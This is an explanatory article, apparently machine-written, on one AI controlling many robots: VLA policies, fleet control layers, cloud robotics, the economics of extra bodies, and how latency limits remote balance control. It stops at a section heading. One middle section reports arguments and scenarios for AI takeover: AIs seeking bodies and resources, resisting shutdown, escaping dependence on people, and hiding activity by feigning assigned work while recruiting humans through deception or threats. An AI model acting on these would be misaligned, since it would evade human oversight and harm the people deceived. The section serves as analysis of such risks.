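# One AI in many robot bodies: reasons to spread and the limits set by hardware

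## What it means for one AI to run many robots

A single artificial intelligence (AI) system can run many robots at once. The robots may all use copies of one trained model, a program on a separate computer may send them their orders, or an operator may combine the two. Manufacturers and journalists call all of these "one AI" or "one brain" with many bodies, but they differ in where decisions happen, what has to travel over the network and what goes wrong when the network fails. An owner may want such a system in order to get more work out of one model, and an AI with its own goals might want one too. Delay, data links, computing power, energy and the supply of machines limit how far either could expand it.

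The Physical Intelligence Team of Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) notes in *Physical AI* that the field has no agreed definition of physical AI, and proposes defining it as artificial systems that perceive, model and act on the physical world through continuous feedback. A few narrower terms are enough to describe one AI in many robots. A body is one physical robot that an AI senses and acts through. A fleet is a group of robots that one operator or one AI system runs.

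### Weights, instances and policies

A trained model consists of weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. Weights are data, so a computer can copy them exactly. An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own inputs and its own working memory. Forty robots loaded with the same weights run forty instances, which start out identical and then receive different streams of camera images. An inference is one run of the model, from input to output.

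A policy is a model or rule that turns what a robot senses into what it does. For robots that handle objects, the leading kind of policy is now the vision-language-action model, or VLA, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam, 2026), a survey of 89 works, developers make a VLA by adapting a model already trained on images and text from the web to output robot actions, so that its general knowledge of objects and words carries over to controlling the robot.

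*FoveaVLA* (2026) gives the standard definition. A VLA is a policy $\pi_\theta(A_t \mid o_t, \ell)$, where $\theta$ is the weights, $o_t$ is the current observation (camera images, the robot's joint positions and similar data) and $\ell$ is the instruction. The output $A_t$ is an action chunk, a short sequence of $H$ future movements. The robot can carry out the first few and then replace the rest with a new chunk. Adamopoulos, Fakhri and colleagues (2026) say in *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* that chunks typically contain 10 to 50 movements. One well-known VLA, π0, produces a chunk every half second and needs at most a tenth of a second to compute it.

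Copying a VLA to a second robot copies only its weights, $\theta$. The second robot's observations differ because it is in a different place, and its instructions may differ too. Kadam reviews evidence that some VLAs with nearly perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene. If such a weakness is in the weights, every robot that runs them has it.

### Three arrangements under one name

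In the simplest arrangement, each robot runs its own copy of the same AI and acts independently, with no program deciding for the group. Thousands of robot vacuum cleaners, for example, run the same software without affecting one another. Copies can still work together, as when the American company Figure gave a shared task to two humanoids with identical neural network weights.

Copies that act alone can run on a shared computer outside the robots. Adamopoulos and colleagues built a system called Robion, in which factory robots send their camera images over Wi-Fi to an edge server, a computer on the same site, and receive action chunks back. In their largest experiment, one server with four graphics processors, the chips that run such models, answered up to 64 robots and met its deadlines for 98 per cent of requests. The server handles every request independently, and its traffic controller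 chooses which processor computes each answer but has no role in dividing jobs among the robots. The experiment also used eight different models. Sharing a computer is therefore weak evidence that anything plans for the fleet as a whole.

In the second arrangement, a central controller, a program that assigns work or sends commands to many robots, makes all the decisions, and the robots only sense and move. A model railway works this way when one control panel runs every locomotive. Because there is only one plan, the robots cannot follow conflicting plans. The drawback is that every correction, even to the angle of a wrist, has to cross the network in time to be useful.

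The third arrangement has a central planner and a local subprocess in each body, much as a taxi dispatcher assigns passengers to cars and leaves steering and braking to the drivers. The planner can work slowly and over a mediocre link because the local subprocesses handle anything that must happen quickly. However, it relies on reports, which may not yet cover everything a subprocess has done.

The link's latency and bandwidth largely determine which of these is workable. Latency is the time between an observation and the arrival of the command that responds to it. Suppose a friend watches over a video call as someone reverses a car, and says "stop" when the bumper nears a wall. If the picture and the word take half a second in total to travel, a car moving at one metre per second goes another half metre before the driver hears anything. Bandwidth is the amount of data a link carries per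 second. On a home connection that streams one film smoothly, five at once may blur or freeze. More bandwidth does not necessarily help the driver, because a link can carry a lot of data and still deliver it late.

### Layered control: the example of KinetIQ

Most jobs involve decisions of very different urgency. Choosing which robot should unload the next pallet can wait a few seconds, but a two-legged robot that has begun to tip must react immediately. Engineers therefore layer several control processes, with slow ones above fast ones.

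Humanoid, a London robotics company, announced a design of this type, called KinetIQ, in February 2026. The company's *Introducing KinetIQ* describes four layers that run at the same time, each using the layer below as a set of tools. The rates and duties that follow are Humanoid's own claims. The Robot Report's *KinetIQ framework from Humanoid orchestrates robot fleets* (2026) repeats them and attributes them to Humanoid, but neither text gives a success rate or outside test results.

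The top layer, which Humanoid calls System 3, assigns work to the fleet and reacts within seconds. It uses task requests, operating procedures and information from the facility's management software to allocate jobs among wheeled and two-legged robots and to arrange for one robot to replace another at a workstation.

System 2 reasons for a single robot, over periods from a second to just under a minute. It uses a language model that also processes images and other inputs to break the goal from System 3 into sub-tasks, and it revises the sequence as the scene changes. It monitors whether the layer below is making progress. When a task stalls, System 2 requests human help through System 3, and a person can then give the robot new instructions in words or take over its movements directly. An operator can save a plan that worked and share it with the rest of the fleet.

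System 1 is a vision-language-action model (VLA). When System 2 prompts it, for example to pick up or pack an object, it sets target positions for parts of the robot's body, usually the hands, torso or pelvis. It makes 5 to 10 predictions per second (5 to 10 Hz), each a chunk of movements spaced at 30 to 50 per second. It reports to System 2 whether the task has succeeded, failed or is still in progress.

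While the robot carries out one chunk, the VLA computes the next from images that will be slightly old by the time it finishes. Without a correction for this delay, the new chunk could start from a position the hand had already left. Humanoid corrects for it with prefix conditioning, which gives the model both the images and the part of the old chunk that the robot will execute during the computation. The new chunk then continues from where that part ends.

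System 0, at the bottom, works out how every joint must move to reach those target positions while keeping the robot balanced. It runs 50 times a second, so it makes five to ten adjustments for each new prediction from the VLA. Humanoid trained it entirely in simulation, on roughly 15,000 hours of experience, using reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts.

*Un „creier” AI permite roboților umanoizi să lucreze împreună*, on the Romanian site TechRider.ro, describes a demonstration video of the intended use. At home, a woman asks a two-legged robot to order cocoa and olive oil. Wheeled robots in a warehouse pick up a bottle and a paper bag and pack them in a box. After delivery, the two-legged robot unpacks the goods and puts them away. Under Humanoid's scheme, System 3 would choose the robot, System 2 would set the order of picking and packing, System 1 would control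 the reach for the bottle, and System 0 would keep the torso steady.

The rate given for the VLA is believable, since a model like π0 that computes a chunk in a tenth of a second could deliver ten per second. Performance across a large fleet is less certain. Humanoid (2026) stated in May that all its robots run on KinetIQ, but large-scale use was still a plan when the company signed its agreement with Schaeffler, a German maker of machine parts. Logistics Manager's *Humanoid signs phased deployment agreement with Schaeffler* reports that the first robots for Schaeffler were due to start work before the end of 2026, with a four-digit number planned by 2032.

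The company Humanoid's description of KinetIQ includes at least three separate networks: a language model, a VLA and a balance controller. They form one system through the way they connect and through a single fleet layer above all the robots. The French site LeBigData's *Humanoid* introduced KinetIQ under a heading that means "one AI, several bodies", and a photo caption in The Robot Report calls it a single AI model. The company does not specify which layers run inside the robot and which run on a server, which determines how much of the stack keeps working when the link drops.

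### From remote brains to cloud robotics

Roboticists began to separate an AI from its body in the 1990s. *Remote-Brained Robots* (Inaba, 1997) described robots whose brain and body were separate "both conceptually and physically" and connected by radio. Researchers separated the two because they expected common sense to require massively parallel computers, and robots that must "carry along heavy brains" are hard to make nimble, according to *A Platform for Robotics Research Based on the Remote-Brained Robot Approach*. *Vision-equipped apelike robot based on the remote-brained approach* described an early machine with two arms and two legs like an ape. Its brain stayed in a "mother environment", where researchers developed it and passed it from one generation to the next.

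The group also faced problems that KinetIQ's designers would recognise. In *Construction and Implementation of Software Platform in Remote-Brained Robot Approach*, Kagami, Inaba and Inoue (1997) aimed to support different types of body, and behaviours with different processing times, within one software framework. *Development of a remote-brained humanoid for research on whole body action* reports that the simple wireless interface, though convenient for work on high-level problems, limited what the robot could do.

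The Tokyo researchers had shown that a robot's brain could be located outside its body. James Kuffner, then at Google, asked what many robots might gain by sharing remote resources, and the term "cloud robotics" dates from his proposal. In *Cloud-Enabled Humanoid Robots* (2010), he credited the small Tokyo humanoids with physically separating hardware from software. He added a shared store of maps, object descriptions and skills, built from the experience of every connected robot, with data centres doing the heavy computing. He named latency and bandwidth as the difficulties when a human operator serves as the remote brain, but was hopeful about networks because, by his figures, mobile broadband speeds had increased 2,400-fold in ten years, from 64 kilobits to 150 megabits per second.

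RoboEarth, a European research project, built such a store. *A World Wide Web for Robots* (Waibel, Beetz and colleagues, 2011) describes a test with two types of robot in a maze of 48 squares. The robots took turns. Each downloaded a table scoring the possible moves from every square, used it to find a way through, corrected the scores and uploaded the table for the next robot. After several rounds all of them could take the shortest path, although their hardware and software differed. In another trial, a robot with no prior knowledge of a mock hospital room downloaded a map, object models and a task description, and used them to serve a drink.

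These were small proofs of concept, and Waibel and colleagues cautioned that more information does not automatically make a robot perform better. But they could cite a larger commercial precedent in the warehouse company Kiva Systems, which had 1,000 robots contributing to a shared model of their surroundings. Their own design kept two such models to allow for an unreliable network. One ran on the robot and refreshed tens of times per second, while the other was stored in the database and sent updates at most once per second.

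Rapyuta, RoboEarth's software for running robot programs in a data centre, made a similar split possible for mapping. In *Cloud-based Collaborative 3D Mapping in Real-Time with Low-Cost Robots*, Mohanarajah, Usenko and colleagues used robots with the kind of processor found in smartphones. Each robot estimated its own motion from its camera and sent selected images to the data centre, which merged the maps of several robots and returned corrected positions.

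Robots can now share more of a skill than they could then. A RoboEarth robot downloaded a task description, but could follow it only with movement and grasping programs written for its own hardware. VLA weights contain much of the skill, so copying them can transfer behaviour that nobody has written down as steps.

### Coherence

A fleet behaves as one AI to the extent that it is coherent, meaning that its instances act on compatible facts, plans and aims. It helps to assess these three separately.

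The instances may not share facts, plans or aims. If someone moves a pallet, one robot may have the new position while the rest still work from the old map. Two robots with the same accurate map can still set off for the same box if they don't share plans. One household robot may have instructions to clear the table while another has instructions to keep it laid for dinner. Exchanging maps and plans will reveal that conflict but not settle it. Identical weights do not prevent such conflicts, because a VLA receives its immediate task through the instruction.

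| Arrangement | Facts | Plans | Aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies acting alone | Shared only as far as training put them into the weights | Separate, unless the copies exchange messages | Same trained tendencies, but tasks depend on each robot's instruction |
| Central controller with simple machines | One record, as fresh as the latest reports | One plan | Set in one place |
| Central planner with a local subprocess in each body | Passed down by the planner, then supplemented by each body's own observations | Common for assignments, separate for execution | Set by the planner and interpreted locally |

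Robots that work together need compatible information, which is a weaker requirement than identical information. Two robots carrying a table must agree on its height and speed, but it does no harm if only one has a map of the next room. RoboEarth's maze robots shared facts and a destination but never needed a joint plan, because they took turns. Humanoid's robots receive tasks from a common fleet layer and can reuse one another's saved plans, but the company describes no direct exchange between the reasoning layers of two robots working side by side.

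## Why an AI or its owner would want many bodies

A trained policy costs almost nothing to copy, but every robot that runs it needs its own motors, sensors and battery. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, argues that a developer could run millions of copies of a powerful AI as soon as training ended, but that factories would need years to produce millions of humanoid robots even after engineers had perfected the design.

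Each copy of an AI needs computing power to run. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* estimates how much, for a hypothetical AI that can do any intellectual work a person could do remotely. It assumes that training the AI would take $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations and that running one copy would take $10^{14}$ per second. The computing power used for training could then supply $10^{30}/10^{14} = 10^{16}$ seconds of running time. That is about 300 million years, or enough for some 300 million copies to work for a year. By Forethought's count in 2025, manufacturers had built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots. If Karnofsky's assumptions are even roughly right, copies of such an AI would far outnumber the robot bodies available to them.

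### Thinking time and handling time

Extra bodies are useful because physical work takes time that faster thinking cannot remove. Suppose a robot needs one hour to plan a new storeroom layout and nine hours to move the boxes, for a total of ten hours. If its AI thinks 100 times faster, the planning takes 36 seconds, but the moving still takes nine hours, so the whole job takes 9.01 hours. If this faster AI divides the moving equally among ten robots, the moving takes 0.9 hours and the whole job about 0.91.

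| Arrangement | Thinking (hours) | Handling (hours) | Total (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One body, ordinary thinking | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| One body, thinking 100 times faster | 0.01 | 9 | 9.01 |
| Ten bodies, ordinary thinking | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Ten bodies, thinking 100 times faster | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.91 |
| Ten bodies, faster thinking, 3 hours of handling indivisible | 0.01 | 3.6 | 3.61 |

Fast thinking cuts the time a task takes by a tenth with one body and by half with ten. An AI that thinks quickly therefore gains a lot from more bodies, and an owner with many bodies gains more from a faster AI than an owner with one.

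The last row of the table shows what happens when the robots cannot divide all the handling. Perhaps three of the nine hours are in a narrow aisle with room for only one robot. For $c$ hours of thinking, a thinking speed-up of $s$, $h_1$ hours of handling that only one body can do at a time, $h_2$ hours that the bodies can divide and $n$ bodies, the total time is

$$T = \frac{c}{s} + h_1 + \frac{h_2}{n}.$$

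No number of extra robots can bring the storeroom job below 3.01 hours. Amdahl's law describes the same pattern in computing, where there is a limit to how much extra processors can speed up a program.

Robots also get in one another's way. Suppose again that all nine hours of work can be divided, but each robot adds three minutes to the job because the others have to wait or make room. Ten robots then take 1.41 hours. Thirteen take about 1.35 hours, the minimum, and 100 take 5.1 hours.

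These limits matter most to someone with one urgent job. An owner with ten storerooms can send a robot to each and finish all ten in 9.01 hours, even if no two robots can share a room. One robot would need about 90 hours. Each room still takes just as long, but the owner gets ten times the output, and the robots can run independent copies of the AI without a central controller.

The amount of handling is fixed in the example, so it understates how much time better thinking can save. A plan that avoided a third of the trips would save a single robot three hours.

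### More experience and spare bodies

Many bodies also gather more experience than one. A hundred robots each working ten hours a day record 1,000 hours of it daily. Forethought notes that such data is expensive to collect, whereas office work already produces documents and meeting notes. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said in January that the company's humanoid robots, called Optimus, were in its factories mainly "so that the robot can learn", according to Electrek's *Musk admits no Optimus robots are doing ‘useful work’ at Tesla* (2026). Tesla has since begun building an "Optimus Academy", where robots will practise tasks to produce training data, according to iProfesional's *Musk quiere 20.000 robots Optimus por semana* (2026).

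More hours help less if they are all alike. A hundred robots lifting the same crate in the same aisle will soon have little new to record. Simulation can also provide experience, and Humanoid trained KinetIQ's balance controller entirely that way. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a laboratory for robot safety, say that π0.5, a VLA, can work in kitchens and bedrooms it has never seen because its training mixture was dominated by data from different robots, web images and hand-written labels. They also describe the embodiment hypothesis, the view that a learner acquires some abilities, such as a sense of how objects fall and collide, more efficiently by acting in the physical world. If so, large fleets might improve an AI's general abilities as well as its handling of objects, but the question is unsettled.

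A fleet can, at least in principle, lose one body without losing much. If a forklift crushes a robot, the owner loses the machine and whatever that instance had recorded but not yet sent, but the weights survive in every other robot. Having many copies doesn't help when the loss comes from a weakness in the weights, because all the copies share it. A job that needs a body in a particular place also stops unless another robot is close enough to take over.

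An AI with spare bodies also needs a way to repair them. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee), a debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee considers a robot that works for a week before a motor in its elbow fails. A thousand such robots would have about 143 breakdowns a day. Lee accepts that an AI could keep up by constantly repairing and replacing them if it needed only 1,000 bodies, but he doubts that anyone could do so at the scale of an economy.

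### What an owner gains

An owner's reasons are mostly commercial. Robots supply labour that brings in revenue, and their data improves the product. These reasons don't require the AI to want anything. A warehouse company would have the same reasons to buy 500 robots that followed fixed rules.

On Tesla's earnings call of 28 January 2026, Musk said that Grok, the AI model made by his company xAI, could manage a future fleet of ten million or more driverless vehicles better than hand-written rules or human managers. He then imagined 1,000 Optimus robots building a refinery for rare earth ores, with Grok as their "orchestra conductor". Grok would be a central planner, and each robot would presumably need a local subprocess to control its own movements.

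This was an owner's plan for a future fleet. Musk called the refinery hypothetical and "not currently in our plans", and he described no test of Grok directing robots. *Tesla reveals $2 billion investment in Elon Musk's xAI* (Mathews, 2026) reports that he expected xAI to help manage the fleets "ultimately". Electrek reports that he said on the same call that Optimus was still in research and development and that Tesla's factories were not using it "in a material way". Tesla has since started production, but the 20,000 a week reported in ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026) is a target for the end of 2027.

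An owner does not always earn more by adding robots or by making them general-purpose. In the debate between Cotra and Lee, Lee recalls visiting Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches along pavements. The robots seemed to work well, and he expected them to be everywhere soon. Six years later they were not, although the company was far bigger. Lee suspects that thin profit margins, the work of making the robots reliable and the need for people to maintain them all slowed the company down. He also points out that a cheap, durable machine can often do 90 per cent of a task if a person sets a box of parts beside it. A humanoid robot that can fetch its own box is a poor purchase for an owner who can use the simpler machine.

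A robot fleet may give its owner economic and political power as well as savings on wages. Alt and colleagues expect robots to concentrate economic power because a fleet needs factories, suppliers and repair services on top of the computing that any AI needs. They also note that a leader who attempts a coup depends on soldiers who may refuse to take part. With automated forces, the leader would need fewer people to agree.

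### Whether an AI would have a motive of its own

An AI might want many bodies for its own purposes, because very different goals call for similar means. An AI trying to cure a disease and one trying to produce as much paper as possible could both use money, energy, computing power and machines that move things. Both would also have a reason to keep running, since neither could pursue its goal if people switched it off. Most goals would therefore give a capable AI some reason to acquire such means, even if nobody had asked it to and it didn't value them for their own sake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. The argument applies well to robot bodies because they are useful for so many kinds of work.

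Several objections weaken this argument. Many goals are limited. For example, a household AI told to clear a table has no use for a second robot once the table is clear. Acquiring resources also has costs, so an AI that could hire a robot for an afternoon might have no reason to own one. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to analyse the argument for agents with randomly chosen desires. He found a bias towards choices that leave more options open later, but no general bias towards acquiring resources. A spare body might keep options open, so a weaker form of the argument is still consistent with his result.

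A more basic doubt is whether an AI would pursue long-term goals at all. A fleet planner that requests three more robots to meet a deadline is carrying out its owner's aim. Many bodies would be useful to an AI with ambitious goals and considerable freedom to act, but that is not evidence that any particular system has such goals or freedom.

For an AI that did have such goals, dependence on people would be a weakness. People maintain power stations, replace failed hardware and build the chips AI runs on, and they could stop if an AI's plans became unacceptable. Robots that could do the same jobs would remove this check. But the robots need chips too. Musk told investors on Tesla's call that without an AI chip, Optimus was just a mannequin. An AI that wanted to be independent would therefore have to control chip production as well as robots.

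Having many bodies could also make an AI harder to switch off. Alt and colleagues note that shutting down a fleet may require people to intervene physically in many warehouses, hospitals and homes. This difficulty applies to robots that can keep working by themselves. If a fleet's policy runs on one server, its operator can stop all the robots from that server, however many buildings they are in.

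### Self-sufficient AI

In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR considers a set of AI systems together with the chips, power supply, factories and robots that sustain them. She calls the set self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. An AI able to run a power station would not qualify if people still ran all the power stations.

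Such AIs would first have to maintain and repair what already existed. To grow, they could make their software more efficient so that more copies fit on the same hardware. Once those gains ran out, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build buildings and power plants for them. Cotra thinks this could happen within five years of January 2026 and is more likely than not within ten.

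Lee expects self-sufficient AI decades later than she does. In their debate, he puts the chance of it arriving within 20 years below 10 per cent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it will never happen.

Part of the disagreement is about what holds robots back. Cotra suspects that humanoid robots are of little use today mainly because their AI is not good enough. If so, a better policy could make an existing fleet useful as soon as the robots had loaded it. Lee gives more weight to the body. Human hands have many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it, and a human body can work for decades. If hardware is what holds today's robots back, copying better weights into them will not be enough, and someone will have to build new ones.

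They also draw different lessons from the past. Lee notes that Waymo's driverless software handled 99 per cent of cases correctly about ten years ago, but nobody could predict how long the rest would take to fix. Cotra replies, in effect, that the AI industry is a different kind of customer because it already automates as much of its own work as it can. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay it by more than a couple of years once AIs were capable enough.

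Chip factories are hard to automate because much of the knowledge needed to run them is in their workers' heads. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra expects companies to train AIs on that knowledge because automating the work would be profitable. She also expects future AIs to be better at learning unfamiliar tasks by trial and error.

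Even a small share of work that machines cannot do could require many people. Cotra asked whether a few thousand people might be enough to support millions of robots. Lee thought not, because the remaining jobs are scattered. If robots do 99 per cent of the work at a Chilean mine, somebody still has to be there for the other 1 per cent. The number of people needed would then depend more on the number of sites than on the hours of work.

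Neither Cotra nor Lee has a count of the people AI now depends on, so both rely on judgement. Cotra guesses tens of millions and wants someone to map the supply chain from mines to data centres. Both would revise their forecasts in response to better robot hands and rising production of humanoid robots. Lee would also look at cost and ease of repair. If robotics improved quickly but companies still bought few humanoids, he would take that as a sign that people would remain essential.

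### The industrial explosion

A self-sufficient AI could get more bodies without buying them, because its robots could build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar call the resulting growth an industrial explosion and divide it into three stages.

In the first, AI directs human workers. It could watch and listen through their phones, advise them as they work, and coordinate many people on one project. Forethought estimates that individual workers might become twice as productive and firms three times as productive, and that the number of manual workers might double as office workers lost their jobs. Multiplying these gives a factor of 12, which the note rounds to about 10. The doubling of manual workers looks the least secure, because as many people would have to move into manual work as already do it.

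In the second stage, robots and other machines replace the human workers and build more of their own kind. Davidson and Hadshar expect this to happen through a network of factories whose machines can together make all the network's parts, not through any one robot copying itself. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build a wide range of structures. Small things can be faster to build. Bacteria, for example, multiply faster than large animals.

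The speed of the second stage depends on the doubling time, which is how long the number of robots takes to double. The world's most recent doubling took six years. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how long a doubling would take if physical technology stayed as it is now but cheap, abundant AI could control robots as well as people control their bodies.

Their preferred method compares the value of factories and machines with the value they add in a year. American manufacturing in 2022 had about 5.4 units of physical capital for every 2.6 units of value added. If all that output went into new capital, the stock would double in $5.4/2.6 \approx 2.1$ years. They then suppose that capable AI management would shorten this by a factor of two to four, which gives a doubling time of roughly a year or less.

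Davidson and Hadshar's other method estimates how soon a robot would pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night and was twice as productive per hour would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. They lengthen this to between one and two years because a rapidly growing fleet would need new factories, which are expensive to build quickly. They then shorten it to about a year or less because AI would replace the paid human thinking that goes into making robots.

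Both estimates are uncertain, and Forethought gives "on the order of a year" in the main text but "a few years" at the end of the appendix. The payback calculation also leaves out repairs. Even in the simplest version of the calculation, a robot has to last five months to pay for itself, so robots like the one in Lee's example, which needs to go back to the factory after a week, could not sustain this growth. The forecast therefore depends as much on robots becoming durable as on AI becoming clever.

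Growth would speed up if experience made robots cheaper. Davidson and Hadshar expect, based on the records of other industries, that the number of robots will double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubles. If the doubling time started at one year and halved after every three doublings, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months and the three after that nine months. There would be 512 times as many robots after five and a quarter years. Growth like this could not continue for long without reaching some limit of energy, materials or construction. Forethought suggests doublings in days or weeks as an upper limit on speed, because fruit flies can double in days and rats in about six weeks. These animals show that fast reproduction is physically possible, but they do not have to build factories to reproduce. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When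 will AI transform the physical world?*, also discuss the case for weekly doublings and the limits that natural resources would impose.

### Power without robot bodies

An AI can get physical work done without robots by hiring people and directing them closely. Lee expects AI could in theory run a whole society through people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them at a reasonable cost, but he does not think people would put up with it. Workers could refuse or leave, so an AI with unwelcome plans would want to avoid depending on them, but one that paid well and did nothing objectionable might have little trouble finding and keeping workers.

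Special-purpose machines are another substitute for general-purpose robots. A driverless lorry or a robot arm bolted to a factory floor is a body in the sense used here, but it can do only a few jobs. An AI with access to thousands of such machines might do a great deal with a modest number of human helpers. Cotra expects that general-purpose robots will eventually be needed for mining, maintenance and unforeseen tasks.

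In Cold Takes, Karnofsky goes further and argues that AIs could gain decisive power even if they started with no bodies. He sets aside why they would want it and supposes that a very large number of AIs, each about as capable as a skilled person, have agreed to work together against humanity. They could earn money through research and trading, then recruit people with payments, promises, deception or threats. Those people could rent servers and buy property for the AIs. Since humans would officially own the property, the authorities might not notice what it was for.

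Karnofsky accepts that people could make things harder for the AIs by unplugging servers, but expects the AIs to find somewhere safe. They might hide their activity on a company's computers by appearing to do their assigned work, or spread across many sites so that closing one did little to stop them. Cotra similarly thinks it plausible that AIs could take and keep control of the world while still relying on people for essential physical work.

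The scenario assumes a lot, above all that so many AIs would share a hostile aim and coordinate without people catching them in time. If these assumptions hold, the AIs could gain power without first having bodies. Karnofsky still expects them to operate some robots remotely and to set up factories that build military equipment, but by then the AIs would have the money and human allies to acquire the robots.

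## How delay limits control from a distance

A robot controlled by a distant computer always acts on old information. How much that matters depends on the job.

### Where the time goes

The delay starts in the camera, which needs several milliseconds to collect light for an image. The robot's computer then compresses the image, and the network carries it to a server, where it may wait behind images from other robots. The server runs the AI model on the image and sends back a command. The robot's motors then take a little more time to build up force.

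The table adds up these steps for a robot 1,000 km from its data centre. The inference time was measured for π0.5 on a desktop graphics card and comes from *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025). The other values are plausible assumptions.

| Step | Time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|
| Camera exposure and readout | 15 |
| Encoding the image | 10 |
| Transmission to the server | 15 |
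| Queueing | 10 |
| Inference | 97 |
| Return of the command | 15 |
| Motor response | 30 |
| Total | 192 |

Faster computers can shorten inference, but the speed of light sets a minimum travel time for signals. Light moves through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so every 1,000 km adds 5 milliseconds each way. A robot on the opposite side of the Earth from its server would wait at least 200 milliseconds for a reply, even if the server answered instantly.

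Real networks are slower than this. *SLA-Aware Distributed LLM Inference Across Device-RAN-Cloud* (Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that round trips over a 5G network in Singapore took about 20 milliseconds to a nearby edge server and 84 milliseconds to a data centre in Mumbai. The two cities are roughly 3,900 km apart, so light travelling through a straight fibre would account for about 39 of the 84 milliseconds.

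When the server is in the same building, inference accounts for most of the delay. Black and colleagues measured 139 milliseconds for a mobile robot, of which the network took 21 and resizing the images 11, and 109 milliseconds for a fixed robot. Jiang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *FutureRTC*, reported a total of about 170 milliseconds, with 99 for the model, 40 for the local network and 30 for processing and storing data. Such figures usually leave out the camera and the motors, so the full time between an event and the robot's response is longer than the published numbers. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026), for example, explicitly excludes the time taken to obtain an observation.

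### Why balance has to be local

A standing robot behaves much like an inverted pendulum, a weight on top of a rod that pivots at the ankle. Let $l$ be the height of the robot's centre of mass and $x$ the horizontal distance by which it has moved from the point directly above the ankle. Once the robot leans a little, gravity pulls it further the same way:

$$\ddot{x} = \frac{g}{l}\,x = p^2 x, \qquad p = \sqrt{g/l}.$$

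A robot that leans while moving outwards is in more trouble than one that leans and is still, so it helps to combine position and speed into a single error, $\xi = x + \dot{x}/p$. Differentiating gives $\dot{\xi} = \dot{x} + p x = p\,\xi$, and so

$$\xi(t) = \xi_0\, e^{pt}.$$

For a centre of mass at 0.9 m, $p$ is about 3.3 per second, and an uncorrected error doubles every 0.21 seconds.

The robot can correct the error by pressing down with its toes or heel, but only while $\xi$ is still within the length of its foot. If the toes are 12 cm in front of the ankle, the largest forward error the robot can stop after a delay $\tau$ is $12\,e^{-p\tau}$ cm. This assumes the ankle then responds at once and with full force.

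| Delay (seconds) | Growth of the error | Largest error the foot can stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.07 times | 11.2 cm |
| 0.1 | 1.4 times | 8.6 cm |
| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 4.5 cm |
| 0.43 | 4.1 times | 2.9 cm |
| 2 | about 740 times | 0.16 mm |

With a two-second delay, a disturbance of a fifth of a millimetre would be too large for the robot to correct without taking a step. A step could prevent a fall, but only if the robot took it before the error grew beyond the reach of its leg.

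Delay can topple a robot even when nobody pushes it. A common way to balance is to apply a correction proportional to the lean and another proportional to its speed. If both measurements are $\tau$ seconds old, the motion follows

$$\ddot{x}(t) = p^2 x(t) - k_p\, x(t-\tau) - k_d\, \dot{x}(t-\tau),$$

where the gains $k_p$ and $k_d$ set the strength of each correction. A late correction may arrive when the robot is already swinging back, and then it adds to the swing. *Stability, Delays and Multiple Characteristic Roots in Dynamical Systems* (2021) gives the critical delay, beyond which no choice of gains works, as $\sqrt{2l/g}$. This equals $\sqrt{2}/p$, or about 0.43 seconds for the robot in the example.

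The result follows from looking for solutions of the form $e^{\lambda t}$, which must satisfy

$$\lambda^2 - p^2 + (k_p + k_d\lambda)\,e^{-\lambda\tau} = 0.$$

As the delay increases, the range of gains that keeps the robot upright shrinks, and it disappears when this equation has a triple root at $\lambda = 0$. At a triple root, the first three coefficients of the expansion in powers of $\lambda$ are zero, so $k_p = p^2$, $k_d = k_p\tau$ and $1 - k_d\tau + k_p\tau^2/2 = 0$. Substituting the first two into the third gives $p^2\tau^2 = 2$.

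Usable delays are much shorter than 0.43 seconds. Near that limit, the control gains have to be almost exactly right, and a small sensor error or a brief network slowdown is enough to destabilize the robot. The robot also has to withstand pushes, and the table shows how quickly the largest push it can absorb shrinks as delay increases.

The shape of the body also changes the limit. *Bifurcation Analysis of Systems with Delays* (2020) notes that shortening a pendulum has the same effect as lengthening the delay. A small robot with its centre of mass at 0.3 m has a critical delay of only 0.25 seconds. Springy ankles raise the limit. *Learning an Intermittent Control Strategy for Postural Balancing* models a human-sized body whose passive ankle stiffness cancels 80 per cent of the toppling force. Ignoring joint friction, this would raise that body's critical delay from 0.45 to about 1 second.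 A robot on a wide wheeled base can avoid the problem, at least when it stands still.

A controller can also compensate for delay by predicting where the body should be now, based on the last measurement and the commands it has sent since. *Controlling stick balancing on a linear track* (Nagy, Milton and Insperger, 2023) compared this strategy with plain delayed feedback by simulating both and comparing the results with recordings of people balancing a 90 cm stick. With a perfect model of the body, prediction could in theory keep a robot upright at delays longer than 0.43 seconds. But a model of the body can't predict that somebody will bump into the robot, and the resulting error grows until the controller receives a measurement of it.

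By these numbers, a server in the same building could balance a robot, since a round trip of 20 milliseconds is well inside the limit. However, that round trip would take up the whole cycle of a balance controller that runs 50 times a second, as KinetIQ's does, and a half-second dropout could make the robot fall. The controller is small enough to run inside the robot, which avoids that risk. The case for local balance is stronger when the server is on another continent, because the travel time alone would use up much of the margin.

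### How much delay each task allows

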